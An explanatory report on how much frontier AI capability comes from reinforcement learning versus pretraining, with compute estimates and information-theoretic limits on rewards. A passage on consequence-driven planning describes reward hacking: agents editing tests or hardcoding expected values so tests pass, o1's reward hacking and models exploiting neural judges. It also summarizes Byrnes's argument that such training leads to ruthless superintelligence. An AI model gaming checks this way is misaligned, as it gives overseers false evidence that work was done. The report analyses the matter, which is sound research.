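# How much of frontier AI capability will come from reinforcement learning: the forecasts and the evidence

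## What is being forecast, and how imitation and reward training differ

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from two main kinds of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts it according to how well each attempt turned out. Before 2024, developers used RL mainly to make pretrained models helpful and well-behaved. RL is now a major part of building frontier models, and researchers disagree about how much more it can improve their capabilities. They are trying to forecast whether further gains, as training grows, will come mainly from better prediction of human text or from rewards for results.

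OpenAI's history can be read in two ways that conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most techniques in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, credits 18 months of OpenAI's progress to the later stages of training alone, on the grounds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all reused one base model, GPT-4o. A base model is a model after pretraining and before any RL. Explaining the difference requires some detail on how each kind of training works.

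### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how such a model is trained. Its weights start as random numbers. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token from the preceding tokens alone. The algorithm then measures the error against the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

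*Surprisal* measures how badly a model predicted a token. If the model gave the true token a probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p, in bits. In the passage "The capital of Germany is Berlin", a model that gave "Berlin" a probability of 1/2 incurs 1 bit of surprisal; at 1/8 it incurs 3 bits, and at 1/1,024 it incurs 10. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average surprisal over all the tokens. Lower is better, and developers usually report it on text that they held back from training. The total surprisal is also the fewest bits in which someone with the model could store the text and recover it exactly, which is why Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so it measures the base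 model by itself.

Imitation training doesn't target arithmetic or planning directly, but the text the model learns to predict contains both. *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2023), gives the example of "2+2", which tends to be followed by the right answer in human writing, so a model has to learn some arithmetic to predict well. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts bug reports and proofs learns something of how people debug and prove things. *Foom & Doom 2*, by the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025), stresses how odd the mechanism is. The model's prediction that a person would write a certain word next directly becomes its output, without any desire to imitate anybody. By contrast, a person who watches somebody skateboard learns something about skateboarding but may have no desire to try it.

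### One step of reinforcement learning

Pretraining fits a model to a fixed body of outside text, while RL trains it on its own output. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) centers its account of the two methods on this difference. For RL, developers need an *environment*, which consists of a task, its tools, its starting state and a way to score the result. The easiest scores to obtain are *verifiable rewards*, which a program can compute by, for example, checking whether an answer matches a reference or whether code passes its tests.

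The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in unusual detail. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, and a single step of it fits into a small example. Take a math problem with a known answer. The model writes eight separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program gives a reward of 1 to every attempt with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose two are right. The group average is 2/8, or 0.25, so each correct attempt stands 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Those differences, +0.75 and −0.25, are the weights for the update. DeepSeek's formula then divides them by the spread of the group's rewards:

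A = (r − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

With two successes in eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the weights become about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The algorithm changes the model to make the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those weights. It then repeats the process on other problems with the slightly altered model.

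Because each attempt is weighted by how its reward compares with the group average, a rare success counts for more than a common one. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of +0.875 before rescaling, but if seven succeed, each gets only +0.125. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. As *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this scoring also gives every token in an attempt the same value, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The difference emerges only over many attempts, because pointless detours also appear in failures.

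Two limits keep each update small. The formula gives no extra credit for changing an attempt's probability beyond a set ratio, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed the required format, not on the reasoning in between. On AIME 2024, a difficult American high school math contest, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

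### Why it starts from a base model

Developers do not skip pretraining because RL needs some successes to reward, and a group of equal scores teaches the model nothing. A model with random weights produces random tokens, so its attempts at a math problem would all fail and score the same. Byrnes gives admittedly made-up odds of solving a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ at random initialization, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. In groups of 16 attempts, no group will ever contain a success at 10⁻⁵⁰, but about one in 60 will at 0.1% and one in seven at 1%. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME, and at that rate a typical problem would yield at least one success in more than nine groups out of ten.

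According to an early-2025 primer from the research group Epoch AI, RL had long worked well in closed worlds such as Go and StarCraft II, but it was unclear whether it would work for mathematical reasoning in language, which seems to need broad knowledge of the world. Language models encoded that knowledge, but earlier attempts to improve their reasoning with search methods borrowed from game-playing had only modest success, and having a model like the original GPT-4 reason for longer gave sharply diminishing returns.

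The change came with o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 as a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, now called a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that RL taught the model to refine its strategies, notice mistakes and try a different approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt each, and GPT-4o solved 12%. In competitive programming, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human contestants and GPT-4o the 11th. o1's accuracy rose with more RL and with more time spent on each answer. But human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks, where there is no answer key to train against.

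The o1 comparison combines the effects of better training and of far more computation per answer. These are hard to separate because the training itself leads the model to use more computation. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. When the developers raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, both response length and scores jumped. RL improved these models partly by making long reasoning useful enough to justify the extra computation.

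DeepSeek also left out the usual intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions written by people. The company said it did so because human examples cap performance at the human level and keep the model from finding approaches that people would not take. That was a hypothesis, and researchers still dispute whether RL leads models to such new approaches or mostly makes them choose more reliably among approaches they could already use.

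### Plans copied from people and plans selected for results

Byrnes, following tailcalled, asks why an AI takes any particular skillful step, since random output would almost never amount to a competent plan. One explanation is that people write such steps in similar circumstances (*imitation-derived planning*), and the other is that training rewarded the results of such steps (*consequence-driven planning*).

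Suppose an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. It runs the test, reads the error message and opens the file named in it. This plan is imitation-derived if the agent follows it because thousands of programmers have described doing the same in forum posts and bug reports, and consequence-driven if the agent follows it because training runs that began this way ended with a passing test more often than others. An observer could not tell which from these three steps. The difference appears when the most rewarded approach is one that few programmers would write down. Training might favor generating two hundred slightly different patches and keeping whichever one passes, which is tedious for a person but easy for a machine. It might also favor editing the test, or adding a line that returns the expected value only for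 the input used in the test. A scorer that checks only whether the test passes gives all of these the same reward as an honest repair.

Some uses of RL don't select for consequences in this sense. As tailcalled notes, when OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT on human ratings, the raters judged whether a suggestion sounded good without carrying it out to see what happened. The reward therefore reflected the raters' opinions about plans, which is closer to imitation than the name "reinforcement learning" suggests. Rewards from running the code or checking the answer don't depend on such opinions.

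The distinction matters for risk because plans copied from people tend to carry over the writers' habits and restraints, while plans selected for their results need not resemble anything a person wrote. Plans selected for results keep human restraints only where the reward favors them or where training has not yet removed them. Small cases have already appeared. OpenAI reported reward hacking in its tests of o1, meaning that the model got the reward without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit such judges in large-scale RL. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning, and when DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, performance fell slightly. Language mixing is harmless, but it illustrates how reasoning can drift away from how people write when the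 reward does not depend on how the reasoning looks.

Byrnes draws a much darker conclusion in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), arguing that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will pursue goals ruthlessly by default. Byrnes considers two possibilities. If language models keep drawing their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will. Otherwise, somebody will find a way to make language models draw fully on consequences. Byrnes expects ruthless systems in both cases. A commenter objected that a model built on human imitation might pursue consequences as people do, with human-like goals and social instincts intact. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences there, they would need some way to decide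 which new ideas to keep. Byrnes holds that only a check against consequences could do this without errors piling up, so the influence of pretraining would slowly fade. The reply has some force over thousands of years, but it doesn't specify how fast that influence would fade, which a forecast for the next few generations of models needs.

### Three meanings of "share"

When people say that RL accounts for most of AI progress, or little of it, they may mean its share of training compute, its share of capability gains, or how much it shapes the way a model plans. These can differ greatly for the same model.

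The compute share is the easiest to define, since it only requires counting arithmetic operations or dollars. It has changed fast. Epoch AI's primer cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL phase for R1, when leading labs often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents industry estimates that, by late 2026, RL and the other training after pretraining took more than half of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. The R1 case shows that a small share of compute can accompany a large share of the gains, at least on math.

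RL's share of the gains is harder to determine, because the effects of the two stages multiply. RL raised R1-Zero's score by 62 points, from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the same RL on random weights would have produced nothing. The share also depends on the scale used. On Byrnes's invented odds, pretraining raises the chance of success from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1%, which is about 156 doublings, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 30%, which is about eight. Pretraining therefore accounts for 95% of the doublings but only 0.1 of the final 30 percentage points. Byrnes prefers to count in doublings and concludes that capabilities come almost entirely from imitation. Counting doublings is a reasonable way to ask where a skill originated, but many of those 156 doublings come from learning to write grammatical sentences, which weak and strong models do equally well.

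For forecasting, it is more useful to hold the base model fixed and measure how much capability still changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given base-model loss rises about half as fast as the frontier as a whole (95% interval 35% to 75%). That would leave a large part of the growth to better base models, which are still improving at prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

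No comparable number exists for the share in planning, and the other two are poor substitutes for it. If the rewards mostly selected good human habits over bad ones, a lab could spend most of its compute on RL and still get an agent that repairs programs much as a careful engineer would, only more reliably. A run using much less compute but a poorly designed scorer could teach the same base model to edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

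## How much computing power reinforcement learning uses

AI companies keep secret most of the numbers needed to calculate RL's share of training compute. Developers have *disclosed* some figures. Outsiders have *estimated* others from published details such as the number of training steps, or *inferred* them from indirect signs such as executives' remarks. For DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case, RL took well under 1% as much arithmetic as pretraining and cost about 5% as much. For the strongest models of 2026, public figures don't show whether RL or pretraining used more compute.

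### Counting the arithmetic

Developers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Running a model on one token takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition for each of the N active parameters (the weights the model uses for that token). Learning from the token takes about 4N more, because the algorithm must work backward through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. Pretraining therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token. In many recent models, N is much smaller than the total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

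Training on a token takes about 6N floating-point operations, where N is the model's parameter count. In RL, the model also has to generate the token, which takes another 2N, so each token in a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) requires about 8N. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds an optional 2N for running a reference copy of the model, which is used to limit drift. Grading the attempts with another model takes additional compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) recommends that researchers report both their total compute and how they divided it among generation, learning and feedback, because the same total produces fewer attempts with a larger model.

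Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, so N = 10¹¹. The costs are:

- Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- RL on 1 trillion rollout tokens: 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 7% of pretraining.
- RL that matches pretraining: 1.2 × 10²⁵ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 1.5 × 10¹³, or 15 trillion rollout tokens.

RL uses as much arithmetic as pretraining once the model has generated three quarters as many tokens as it read in pretraining, whatever the model's size. For a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, that is 15 trillion generated tokens, or 750 million attempts if each averages 20,000 tokens.

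### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate and the bill

In early 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* made this kind of estimate for R1-Zero. DeepSeek had not yet published how many attempts the model made per step, so Epoch AI borrowed the settings from the company's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each. Over about 8,000 steps, with an average attempt of 4,000 tokens, that gave roughly 2 trillion tokens and a total of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI also used 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but it arrived at that number differently, counting 4 for generation, because DeepSeek's attention mechanism requires unusually heavy arithmetic, and 4 for the backward pass.

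Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining, and named the number of attempts per step as its biggest uncertainty. It assumed 65,536 attempts per step, and its settings imply more than 500 million attempts over the whole run. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 512 per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Epoch AI also assumed that attempts averaged 4,000 tokens and reached about 8,000 near the end of training. With those lengths and the disclosed number of attempts, its formula gives 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The original estimate, which people still cite, was therefore probably 50 to 100 times too high.

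The cost did not fall nearly as much. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature* in September 2025 reports a training cost of $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, excluding the cost of the base model. It attributes 101,000 chip-hours to R1-Zero, 5,000 to making fine-tuning data and 41,000 to R1 itself. At $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero cost about $202,000, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure.

The estimate of RL's FLOP fell by a factor of 50 or more but its estimated cost fell only by a factor of five, so the chips must have done far less useful work per hour than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI had calculated that pretraining achieved about 23% of the chips' theoretical peak and assumed that RL would do about as well. At the same peak speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours could have delivered 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its training used about 1% to 2% of that, or somewhat more if its attempts averaged over 8,000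 tokens. Epoch AI had considered and rejected a utilization as low as 5%. By this estimate, R1-Zero's RL took about 0.2% to 0.4% as many FLOP as pretraining but almost 4% as many chip-hours.

### Why the same arithmetic costs more in RL

Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. In pretraining the whole passage already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens at once. When a model writes, the chips have to fetch its weights from memory again for every new token, and they spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers generate many attempts at once so that each fetch yields a token for every attempt, but the attempts differ in length, and chips can sit idle while the longest ones finish.

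One remedy is to pause long attempts, update the model and resume them later. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the extra computation this requires. After each update, the intermediate results stored for a paused attempt are out of date, so the new version of the model has to reprocess the text written so far. The developers chose large batches partly to spread this computation over more attempts.

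The report also breaks down what the developers spent on RL for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, training on them for 43.5% and grading them for 12.7%. Training should take three times as many FLOPs per token as generation (6N against 2N). Since the two cost about the same, each FLOP of generation cost roughly three times as much as each FLOP of training. Some of the difference may come from attempts that the developers generated but threw away.

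Before the training step, developers can drop any group of attempts that all received the same score, so discarded attempts are a normal part of the method. Developers avoid the 6N of computation per token for training on these attempts, but they have already used the 2N for generating them. If they discard half of all attempts, each token that the model learns from takes 4N to generate and 6N to train on, or 10N in total.

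Outsiders have only a rough idea of how inefficient RL is at the largest companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed. For RL, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. R1-Zero falls at the bottom of the appendix's range, but it was an early run, and larger companies have had strong reasons to improve since.

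These rates raise the cost of RL relative to pretraining for the 100-billion-parameter model. If a chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and costs $2 an hour, pretraining at 30% of peak takes about 11 million chip-hours, or $22 million. RL on a trillion tokens at 10% of peak takes 2.2 million chip-hours, or $4.4 million. RL then costs 20% as much as pretraining, although it uses only 7% as many FLOP. At 5% of peak, it would cost 40% as much. At 10% of peak, the two stages would cost the same at 5 trillion rollout tokens, although they would not use equal FLOP until 15 trillion.

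None of this includes failed experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including both pretraining and later stages, took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A separate Epoch AI analysis from 2025 suggests that RL could need a lot of experimentation, since developers may have to test many problems and reward models in parallel to learn which work. No company has published how it splits its experiments between RL and pretraining.

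### The public record from o3 to MiMo-V2.6

Few developers have published an RL budget, and hardly any give it in FLOP.

| Date | Model | Figure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP and about $1 million for RL | Estimated; later disclosures imply much less |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10 times the training compute of o1 | Disclosed; that it refers to RL is inferred |
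| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours of RL | Disclosed; the conversion to 10²³ FLOP is estimated |
| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP for RL | Estimated |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale" | Disclosed, without a number |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 for training after the base model | Disclosed |
| October 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million for RL | Disclosed |
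| December 2026 | Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP in total | Disclosed |

The figure of a tenfold rise from o1 to o3 comes from a chart OpenAI showed when it launched o3. The chart plots scores on the AIME math contest against training compute, but the presenters did not say which kind of training. Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly RL. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

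To gauge how much compute o1 and o3 used in RL, Epoch AI looked at other reasoning models and found that two, R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, seemed to have used more than 10²³ FLOP. It concluded that o1 and probably o3 were below the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but not by many orders of magnitude. Both reference points now look less reliable. R1's RL probably used closer to 10²² FLOP, and the Llama-Nemotron figure assumes that the chips ran at 30% of peak. At 1% to 10% of peak, Nvidia's 140,000 chip-hours would come to between 5 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²² FLOP.

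Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used even less, with an RL stage of only 90 steps and eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step. But both Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron had first learned to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so their small RL runs are weak evidence of how much computing power a company needs when it has no such model to copy.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". He said companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. The $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed for R1 fits his description of spending at the time. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that o3's RL took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, which cost far more than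 the roughly $3 million that ten times R1's disclosed cost would give. That guess relies partly on rumor, but R1 is also a poor guide to OpenAI's spending because o1 was probably a bigger model. The plausible range for o3 therefore spans more than a factor of ten.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) made the boldest claim of that year. The company said it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale", on more than ten times as much compute as before, with a sixfold gain in training efficiency. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the increase as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. At the launch, according to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba instead claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model, which xAI had no obvious way to know.

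"Pretraining scale" could mean the same number of FLOP, the same number of chip-hours or the same cluster. The lowest outside guesses for Grok 3's pretraining are about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4's RL took as many chip-hours as Grok 3's pretraining but ran at a third of the efficiency, it would have used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Even then, it would have used thousands of times as much compute as R1's RL. The claim is credible as a rough indication of size, since xAI had the chips, but it is too imprecise to determine RL's exact share of training compute.

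Developers of open models report much smaller figures. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The larger sum is about nine times R1's disclosed cost. At $2 per chip-hour, it would buy roughly 2 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²³ FLOP on chips like Nvidia's H100 running at 5% to 20% of peak. That is about as much as Epoch AI originally attributed to R1.

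### Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the disclosure to Kaplan, while IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) attributes it to another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish. According to the fullest account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish posted the figure on X and Kaplan explained it in an essay the same day. Kaplan argued that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that pretraining loss is now a better guide to capability than total compute.

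It is less certain whether the figure includes RL. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that a later post on X clarified that it does, and links to McCandlish's account. The report is second-hand, but it fits the disclosure's wording, which concerns the compute needed to train the released models. It also fits the disclosure's purpose, which was to argue that laws that apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

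If the total includes RL, then RL for most of these models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But this limit allows almost any split between pretraining and RL. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, so its RL could use anywhere from almost nothing to 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper figure is more than seven times the pretraining compute and corresponds to 110 trillion rollout tokens.

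The word "most" also allows for exceptions, possibly including the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, commented under backslashN's post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov had earlier put the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ and lowered that estimate after the disclosure. If a careful outsider can be off by a factor of three or more on pretraining, estimates of frontier RL compute should have even wider margins, because they rest on less public detail.

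Even if single runs are limited, a company can use a very large amount of compute on RL overall. Lambert's industry estimates, which give RL and other late-stage training more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute, cover company-wide use rather than the FLOP in one finished model. Kaplan makes a similar distinction, writing that compute may still be the most important resource in AI development because experiments, synthetic data and RL consume so much of it. A company could run hundreds of RL experiments at low efficiency and release a model whose own training used well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

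## How much a model can learn from one reward

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL gives a model far less information than pretraining does for the same compute. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while outcome-based RL gives it a single reward after thousands or even millions of tokens. Ord calculates that this reduces the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. His calculation holds up as an upper limit on information, but it is much less clear that a model that receives little information can gain only a little capability.

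### Bits per token

Ord measures information in bits of surprisal, the unit of the pretraining loss. GPT-4 chose among about 100,000 possible tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Knowing how often each token appears in text reduces this to about 11 bits. Once pretraining is well underway, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, uses a figure of around 1 bit per token.

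For RL, Ord assumes a round 10,000 tokens per attempt by a reasoning model of o1's generation. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 on AIME problems. One pass/fail reward per 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which raises the ratio above a million. The gap per dollar is even wider, because a rollout token costs more to process than a pretraining token.

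The gap between pretraining and RL narrows if we compare how much information the model can store rather than how much it sees. Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's storage, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its 10¹³ training tokens. That calculation assumes every bit in the weights is usable. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with Ord's 10¹² parameters could store about 0.2 bits per training token, which is 2,000 times RL's limit for 10,000-token attempts instead of 30,000 times.

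### The limit on a pass/fail reward

A pass/fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Suppose it succeeds with probability p. A pass then has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits and occurs in a fraction p of attempts, while a failure has a surprisal of −log₂(1−p) and occurs in the remaining 1−p. The average is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

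When the model's chance of passing a task is p = 0.5, either result gives exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a pass gives 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, and each failure gives only 0.0145 bits because failure is the likely result. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time gives the same average.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
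|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 12.5% or 87.5% | 0.54 | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

The last column matters because algorithms like DeepSeek's learn nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in more than nine groups out of ten.

The formula also quantifies RL's need for a pretrained model. An untrained model that has to produce the next token out of 100,000 equally likely ones receives 16.6 bits if the algorithm reveals the right token. If the model instead guesses and learns only whether the guess was right, it receives 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less.

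Developers therefore need tasks near the edge of the model's ability, and they have to keep replacing them as the model improves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tested how much training near that edge helps. They gave a model eight attempts at each task. When only one or two succeeded, they restarted the model partway through a successful attempt, which made the task easier. When six or seven succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one, which made the task harder. The model learned only from what it wrote after the restart, and the method adjusted the restart points to keep the success rate near 50%.

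On software repair tasks, a model with 14 billion parameters matched the best score of ordinary RL in 66 hours instead of 133, and one with 32 billion did so in 173 hours instead of 268. Some of the time was saved because the model did not have to generate the replayed text again. The smaller model's best score rose only from 27.4% to 29.5%, so the method mainly made learning faster. In a separate math experiment, adjusting only the hard tasks sped up training by a factor of 1.13, while adjusting both easy and hard tasks sped it up by a factor of 1.92. Training on tasks that the model has nearly mastered evidently wastes a lot of compute too. This makes it harder to train reliable agents, because, as Ord notes, many practical uses require success rates above 99%, and at those rates the model learns little from each attempt.

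### A run as large as pretraining

An RL run of 15 trillion rollout tokens uses as much arithmetic as pretraining the same model on 20 trillion. If attempts average 10,000 tokens, the run contains 1.5 billion of them:

- Information from rewards: at most 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or about 190 megabytes.
- Pretraining with the same compute: 2 × 10¹³ predicted tokens, or 6 × 10¹³ bits at Ord's 3 bits each.

Pretraining offers 40,000 times as much information as the rewards. If the model succeeded on only 1% of attempts, the rewards would carry at most 15 megabytes (1.2 × 10⁸ bits). If attempts averaged a million tokens, there would be only 15 million, and the rewards would carry less than 2 megabytes.

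Reinforcement learning can work even when the rewards carry little information. By the same calculation, the rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or 660 kilobytes, and that was enough to raise its AIME score by 62 points.

### How little the model has to store

If rewards carry so few bits, a model should need very little room to store what it learns from them. *LoRA Without Regret* gives a formal reason to expect this. In policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes DeepSeek's, the update from one attempt is a direction multiplied by a weight. The direction is the change that would make the attempt more probable, and it depends only on the model and the text it wrote. The reward affects only the weight, which is the attempt's advantage over the group average. However many parameters the update changes, it therefore can't contain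 more information about what the scorer rewards than that one number does:

I(update; reward function) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B

Here I is the information the update gives about the reward function, and B is the number of distinct values the advantage can take. The limit does not grow with model size. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what its tools return could learn much more from each attempt.

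The lab tested the prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The smallest standard version, rank 1, adds about 3 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B. RL on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, well within the add-on's capacity. Training only the add-on reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. In supervised training on larger datasets, however, small add-ons fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

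*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, by changing only 13 numbers that a fixed random pattern spreads across its weights. The model's average over six math tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all its parameters were trained. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, so 208 bits were enough for about two thirds of the gain from full training. On a test of grade-school word problems, training 13 parameters brought the model to 91% with RL and to 83% with imitation of worked solutions.

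The result has several limitations. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score on the word problems as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, perhaps because of different prompts, so the gain could be 15 points or about 3. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters to perform as well as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in math. The researchers suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer. 208 bits could barely encode a sentence of new mathematics, so it is hard to see what else they could do. But frontier runs deliver millions of times as many bits, so the experiment doesn't establish that they too change only style.

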